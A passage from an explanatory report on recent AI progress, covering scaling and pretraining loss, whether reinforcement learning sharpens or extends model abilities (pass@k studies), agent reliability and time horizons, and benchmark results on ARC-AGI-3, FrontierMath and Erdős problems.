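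Outsiders also cannot work out the compute from the losses. With b = 0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would need about 37 times the effective compute if there were no floor, and about 9,000 times if the floor were 0.5. OpenAI does not know the floor for its own code, so the recovery could reflect a moderate or an enormous increase in effective compute.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR's best guess for Anthropic gave AI a much larger role, but METR was explaining faster progress in finished models, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Pachocki thinks AI's share could grow suddenly. By analogy with models' recent run of fundamental advances in mathematics, he considers a similar run in pretraining conceivable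 as soon as 2027. He concedes that machine-learning research depends more on experiments, which take time and computing power even when ideas are plentiful.

### The case that scaling is running out

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a broader case against scaling in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models often beat much larger older ones, which should not happen if size mattered most. She adds that scaling laws predict pretraining loss well but predict the abilities people want far less reliably. She concludes that developers should put more effort into other sources of progress, such as better data and methods that adapt a model after training. Hooker has since founded a company to pursue such alternatives.

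Magic's results support her first point. The company says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around half a million dollars. If two recipes can differ that much, the size of a training run is a poor guide to the quality of the model. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the compute saving over DeepSeek's model varies by test, from 45-fold on research papers and 48-fold on private code to 127-fold on mathematics.

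But Magic then used its improved recipe to train a model with about ten times more compute, and loss fell by a further 4 per cent on code, 6 per cent on research papers and 9 per cent on mathematics. More compute therefore still helped after the recipe became more efficient. Hooker's examples compare models built with different recipes, while a scaling law applies to models built with the same one, so both sides can be right. They disagree about whether to spend the next dollar on computation or research.

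Stanford's AI100 report, published in the same month as OpenAI's figures, is closer to Hooker's view, since it predicts that the next phase will depend on better algorithms and smaller models. OpenAI's figures suggest that this doesn't mean pretraining had already stopped producing gains. They fit better with the report's prediction about algorithms, because Pachocki credits research as well as compute and doesn't say how much each contributed.

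The strongest supporters of scaling had predicted the recovery. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had insisted that "pre-training isn't dead", according to Transformer, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The lower loss of OpenAI's 2026 models fits their prediction, but it does not prove that larger training runs were the cause, since a sufficiently better recipe could have produced the same loss without one. Limits on data, power and chips could still slow the growth of compute.

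If OpenAI's curve levelled off, the change would be hard to interpret. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as loss approaches its unknown floor, but he also expects each small reduction in loss there to bring a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, the curve could flatten while models improved faster than ever. People could also use this argument to explain away a real plateau, so researchers would need to test what the models could do as well as how well they predicted code.

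## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, at least in the small open-weight models that outsiders can test. After this training, the models often find answers on the first try that previously took them hundreds of tries. They also solve a few problems that they couldn't solve before, but often lose the ability to solve a larger number. This broadly supports Pachocki's view that reasoning draws out abilities learned in pretraining, though outsiders cannot run the same experiments on frontier models. A more reliable model can also finish long tasks that it used to fail every time, so it is hard to distinguish better reliability from new ability.

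### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because a program must be able to check the answers. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on the model's code. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), this requirement limits the method to subjects like mathematics and competitive programming.

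DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same problem, typically 8 or 16.
2. The checking program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
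4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, which is one reason to doubt that the training can teach anything new. But what it learns from those problems may help it with others it has never solved.

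The program checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the training improves the reasoning anyway. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and 90 per cent of those reach the right answer, compared with 30 per cent of the flawed attempts. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts earn more than that on average and flawed ones less, so the updates favour sound reasoning overall. A flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward, and Wen and colleagues accept that this can strengthen bad habits.

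### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Longer reasoning often becomes more common during training because it leads to correct answers more often, even though nobody tells the model how long to reason. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), researchers doubled the maximum length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 training steps, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 55 to 62 per cent. Both then levelled off until the researchers raised the limit again.

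Longer answers cost more inference compute. Users can also spend that compute on separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success on one attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
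| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training that raised p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 2 to 50 per cent would greatly help someone who tries only once. But the untrained model would already have had an 87 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so the training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

For a whole benchmark, researchers calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Putting the average p into the formula would give the wrong result, because models with the same average p can have different pass@k scores. For example, two models might both average 2 per cent on one attempt. If one has a 2 per cent chance on every problem, its pass@100 is 87 per cent, while if the other always solves the same 2 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@100 is still 2 per cent.

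Repeated attempts are most useful to people who can recognise a right answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models submit several answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they were not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit without feedback, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right.

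The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the task. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, nearly doubling the limit from 16 million tokens added 0.3 points.

### Evidence that training only sharpens the model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The main experiments tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on six sets of mathematics problems. Other experiments covered programming and problems with images.

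The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities after reinforcement learning "remain bounded" by those of its base model.

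They also tested whether the untrained model was likely to write the trained model's answers. It usually was, but this test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. The choice of algorithm made little difference. For all six they tried, the trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the untrained model's score with 256 attempts.

Distillation, by contrast, can give small models reasoning that they did not have before. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model however many attempts both were given. It is less clear whether R1 got that reasoning from reinforcement learning or from the much larger base model it started with.

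### Two replies

One objection is that models can guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written-out reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model check each chain several times.

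The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. But when only answers with sound reasoning counted, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems were published after Qwen2.5's training data was collected, so the base model could not have memorised them. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve within a few tries, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

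Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model wrote at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems that it rarely solved. On AIME 2024, it did so for 5 of 6. Lucky guesses also can't explain their programming results, because code is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. Wen and colleagues tested far more AIME answers, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge them and checked only some of its decisions themselves. Their result weakens the case that reinforcement learning adds nothing on hard mathematics, but it doesn't show the same for other subjects.

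The other reply, from Liu and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), was that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, the team suspected that earlier researchers had stopped before the model began to explore, and had often trained it only on mathematics.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its authors had also worked on *ProRL*. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. If training had made no difference, there would have been about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably not due to chance.

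The result also looks less one-sided in percentage terms, because the starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions and so had more to lose than to gain. The trained model no longer solved about 7 per cent of those, but it solved about 6 per cent of the other 841. DeepSeek had already trained the starting model on R1's reasoning, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a model that had learned to reason by distillation, rather than to an ordinary base model.

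### What the 2026 experiments added

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn something new while its pass@256 falls. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably about 12.5 per cent. At that rate its pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent, so more practice on the problem can hardly raise it. But the practice still makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often, which may make it even less likely to try rarer approaches that other problems need.

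Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of problems, going through the set 20 times. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they let it learn only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such problems, but their method gives each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from approaches that failed.

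*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. With few attempts per problem, training can settle on a wrong approach before the model has produced a right one.

Other experiments found that models already had the ability before reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Before the training, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the model's early improvement came from learning the required answer format, but longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

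Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through its training. They argue that its knowledge stayed the same, partly because a simple test of its internal activity detected planted reasoning errors about equally well throughout. But the model's score with 256 attempts rose by 2.4 points, so in this case training did not narrow what it could solve. Wu and colleagues found a small net loss for an OLMo-2 model of the same size on other mathematics problems.

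The table shows how differently the two scores can change. Each arrow points from the earlier or untrained model to the later or trained one.

| Experiment | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: hard graph-colouring puzzles | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Wu and colleagues: puzzles about counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues: two hard mathematics sets, after 5 and 20 rounds of training | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (256 attempts) |
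| Bangera and Gupta: GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256 attempts) |

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k for the base model shows that it could already produce right answers, provided they were not guesses. A low pass@k doesn't show that it couldn't, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have about a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, given an astronomical number of attempts, so a claim that a model "can" solve something means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

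Whether an ability was "already there" in practice also depends on how many attempts the user can check. Someone who can test programs automatically might be happy to generate 100 to find one that works, but someone who needs legal advice can't pick the one sound answer out of 10,000. For that person, training that raised the success rate from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent would, for practical purposes, have added a new ability.

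All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier companies train much larger models and keep their base models private, so the balance between gains and losses may differ in those models. McFadyen and colleagues tested this less directly by comparing three successive releases each from OpenAI and Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They also included cybersecurity results from an overlapping set of models.

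Later models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared. On all of them except HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, later models also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. This is good evidence against the idea that recent frontier models have gained only in reliability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because newer models may also have better pretraining.

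The study also doesn't cleanly separate ability from reliability. It counted a task as newly solvable if a model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard only 8 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance would meet it 81 per cent of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities could therefore be tasks the older models could already solve occasionally.

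### Why small gains in reliability matter so much

Long tasks magnify differences in reliability. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing is p^n. That chance falls to 50 per cent when n = ln 0.5/ln p.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
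| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the longest tasks it can complete ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues studied how standard and reasoning models carry out long tasks by giving them an artificial one. Researchers can lengthen such a task or score its steps one at a time to see directly how errors build up, which METR's collection of unrelated tasks does not allow.

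Real agents can also recover from errors. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes, it behaves like one that gets 99.5 per cent right, and its 50 per cent horizon doubles to 138 steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that, in transcripts of failed runs, newer models were much better at changing course after a mistake, whereas older ones tended to repeat the failed action.

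Errors compound over many steps, which also makes pass@k results harder to interpret. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes previously unsolvable problems solvable by improving skills the model already has. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would finish about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 1,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it would finish in about 8 per cent of attempts and almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. This improvement could accurately be described as a new ability, based on pass@100, or as better reliability, based on the individual steps.

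### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so short

Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50 per cent horizon as the half-life. For every model, the 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon.

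METR's measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than that. In the original paper, they were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 per cent horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 27 minutes at 80 per cent success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. The 50 per cent estimate is very uncertain, and if the true value were near the bottom of its range, just under two hours, the ratio would be close to a quarter. In the original data, both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days at 80 per cent and every 207 at 50 per cent, so the ratio between them stayed about the same as models improved.

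The low ratios mean success falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than Ord's model predicts. By 2026 he had changed his mind, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates decline as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The model's failure rate would stay constant during each task, yet its 50 per cent horizon would be about 83 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 14, a ratio of 0.17.

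Running the same task twice can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, succeeding twice at the shorter task is less likely than succeeding once at the longer one. Zhao found that the five frontier models in METR's original release succeeded twice too often for a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also requires several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and the results could just mean that human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model.

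This affects how well an 80 per cent horizon measures reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour might finish every one-hour task on half of its attempts, or it might always finish half of those tasks and never finish the others. Other researchers whom Zhao cites found that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. The models METR tested therefore tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons probably comes more from tasks that they cannot do than from random slips on tasks that they can.

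### Have models actually become more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy has risen more than reliability, almost the opposite of what we would expect if frontier models now mostly improved in reliability. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each task five times. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after removing τ-bench tasks with known errors. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers call this "an industry-wide plateau".

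The overall score combines several qualities that improved at different rates. Newer models were clearly better at estimating how likely they were to be right, but only modestly better at coping with reworded instructions. They were little more consistent in whether they succeeded when they repeated a task. They also broke fewer rules, which the researchers scored separately.

Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and so do five failures, while four successes and one failure give 0.36. If a model that used to fail a task every time now succeeds four times out of five, its consistency score falls by almost two-thirds, even though it has become far more useful. The researchers chose this measure to keep reliability separate from accuracy. Their flat consistency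 results are therefore compatible with those of McFadyen and colleagues, who looked only at tasks that a model could solve and found that newer models solved them more often.

A later study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), repeated several of these measurements on five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It used CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, which is partly inevitable because a model that almost always succeeds has little room to vary. The models underestimated their own work, succeeding in 93 per cent of runs but stating an average confidence of 32 per cent.

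*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) found some progress in function calling, where a model chooses and uses software tools. In earlier work, some models' chance of succeeding every time had fallen by almost half by the fourth repeat. For newer models, it fell more slowly but still noticeably.

Current models can differ widely in how consistently they perform the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions and found that the score changed on 18 per cent of them for the most stable model and 46 per cent for the least stable. The rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so a benchmark average would have hidden this inconsistency.

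Models would still fail at many tasks if they were more consistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks and on versions of them with added hazards. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 93 to 46 per cent when hazards were added. Thirteen models attempted each task four times, and all thirteen failed more tasks on every attempt than they solved only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of the ordinary tasks in one attempt but only 44 per cent of the hazardous ones in four. These models failed mainly because they lacked the ability to handle the harder conditions.

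Two of the strongest models of autumn 2026 differ in how many tasks they can do and how reliably they do them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each model five runs at each of a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15 of them. Across all runs, Opus earned full marks 26.6 per cent of the time and Astra 23.4 per cent, so Opus's first attempt at a new task is at least as likely to succeed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* suggests Opus for users who can run several attempts and check them, and Astra for those who need a single attempt to be right, but the overall rates don't support the second suggestion. Astra's advantage is in repeated work, because it will probably succeed again at a task it has already done once.

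## Have recent models done things that earlier models could not do at all?

Yes, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra has settled open problems that four other strong models failed to settle under the same conditions. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Some other apparent leaps look smaller after accounting for the software around the model or for a scoring rule that exaggerates jumps.

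### A test for a new ability

A success is good evidence of a new ability if earlier models score near zero on the same task, even with many attempts and a comparable budget, and someone other than the developer has checked the result. Earlier models need many attempts because pass@k experiments show that a model can fail most of the time at a task it can already do.

Outside checking matters for such claims. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

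A model can produce a breakthrough result without a breakthrough in method. It might solve a famous problem because its developer found a new way to train it, or because the developer ran ten thousand copies of it for days. Either success would count against the claim that newer models only do old tasks more reliably, but only a new method would answer people who say the field has had no recent paradigm-level breakthrough. Outsiders can often check a result, but companies keep most of their methods secret.

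### Why steady progress can look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules produced most of these leaps. Errors compound over the tokens of an answer. As a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 90 per cent in steps of 10 points, its share of fully correct ten-token answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 0.6, 3, 11 and then 35 per cent. The model improves steadily, but a chart of its fully correct answers stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer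 and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden rise became gradual.

Later work supports them only in part. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models, so at least some abilities are predictable with a smooth measure. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. OpenAI's claim that loss levels are linked to abilities is similar but looser.

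The scoring argument explains why leaps are hard to predict, but the leaps are still real. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a model that completes a correct proof for the first time has done something new, even if it only became more reliable at each step.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. When it released the games in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. All three scores used ARC Prize's Standard harness.

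Many people instead saw a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harnesses differed. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both.

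| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (cost) | Provider Adapter harness: score (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The harness was the same, so the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent came from the model. Higher spending doesn't explain Astra's best scores, because its most expensive runs were among its worst. But the harness affects scores so much that it's hard to say what earlier models could not do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. In one game, no frontier model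 on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. A cleaner test of whether Astra can do something new would also run the models of March 2026 in the Provider Adapter harness.

The scoring rule also makes the rise look steeper. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level therefore earns 1 per cent of the credit. Some models that scored near zero in March may have completed levels, but inefficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort.

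Astra probably didn't memorise the games, because ARC Prize keeps the ones it used for these scores private. The results don't rule out that OpenAI trained it on similar games. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability but does not claim that it matches general human intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### FrontierMath and the open Erdős problems

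The hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, has about 50 problems with known answers. In autumn 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in one run and 17 per cent across two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent the following spring. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

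Repeated attempts probably wouldn't have closed that gap for the 2025 models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with more than 90 runs of other models and systems, and estimated that the share of FrontierMath problems solved at least once would level off below 70 per cent. Epoch made that estimate before it corrected the problems, so faulty ones may have lowered it.

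OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, so it could have trained its models on them. If it had, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20, though the difference could be chance. These figures are for GPT-5.4 Pro and are not evidence about Astra.

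Open problems mostly avoid this worry because developers have no published solutions to train on. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Bloom chose them as the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open problems on his website. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Every model got the same harness and one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help.

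Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it settled three more. The table includes all of Astra's attempts at these five conjectures.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
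| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set could be smaller than this by at most a fixed factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n when n is large enough.

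The benchmark shows a real difference between models, since the harness and budget were the same, but it doesn't show that the older ones could never succeed. Astra settled problems 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models made only eight attempts at them in total, and all failed. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, all eight would fail only 0.4 per cent of the time, but with a 10 per cent chance, they would all fail 43 per cent of the time.

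The older models may also have found arguments that they couldn't translate into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that settled another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. Astra's results are better controlled than earlier ones, but they are not the first of their kind.

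Spending more helped a little. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while all of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Another 172 attempts, at 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. Enormous amounts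 of computation on each problem therefore can't explain most of the results. But OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't fully judge how much human guidance the model had.

Checking has been slow. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, but an expert still has to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Lean's mathematical library, says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the Lean proofs appear to prove something weaker, though he hadn't confirmed this himself. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but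 some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Bloom's list of Erdős problems is a better check, because he chose it before the release. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many from OpenAI's manuscripts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI can't have reached that number just by announcing its successes on obscure, easy problems. However, the result isn't directly comparable with Astra's score, because the harness and budget were different.

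The release also includes a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. But Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

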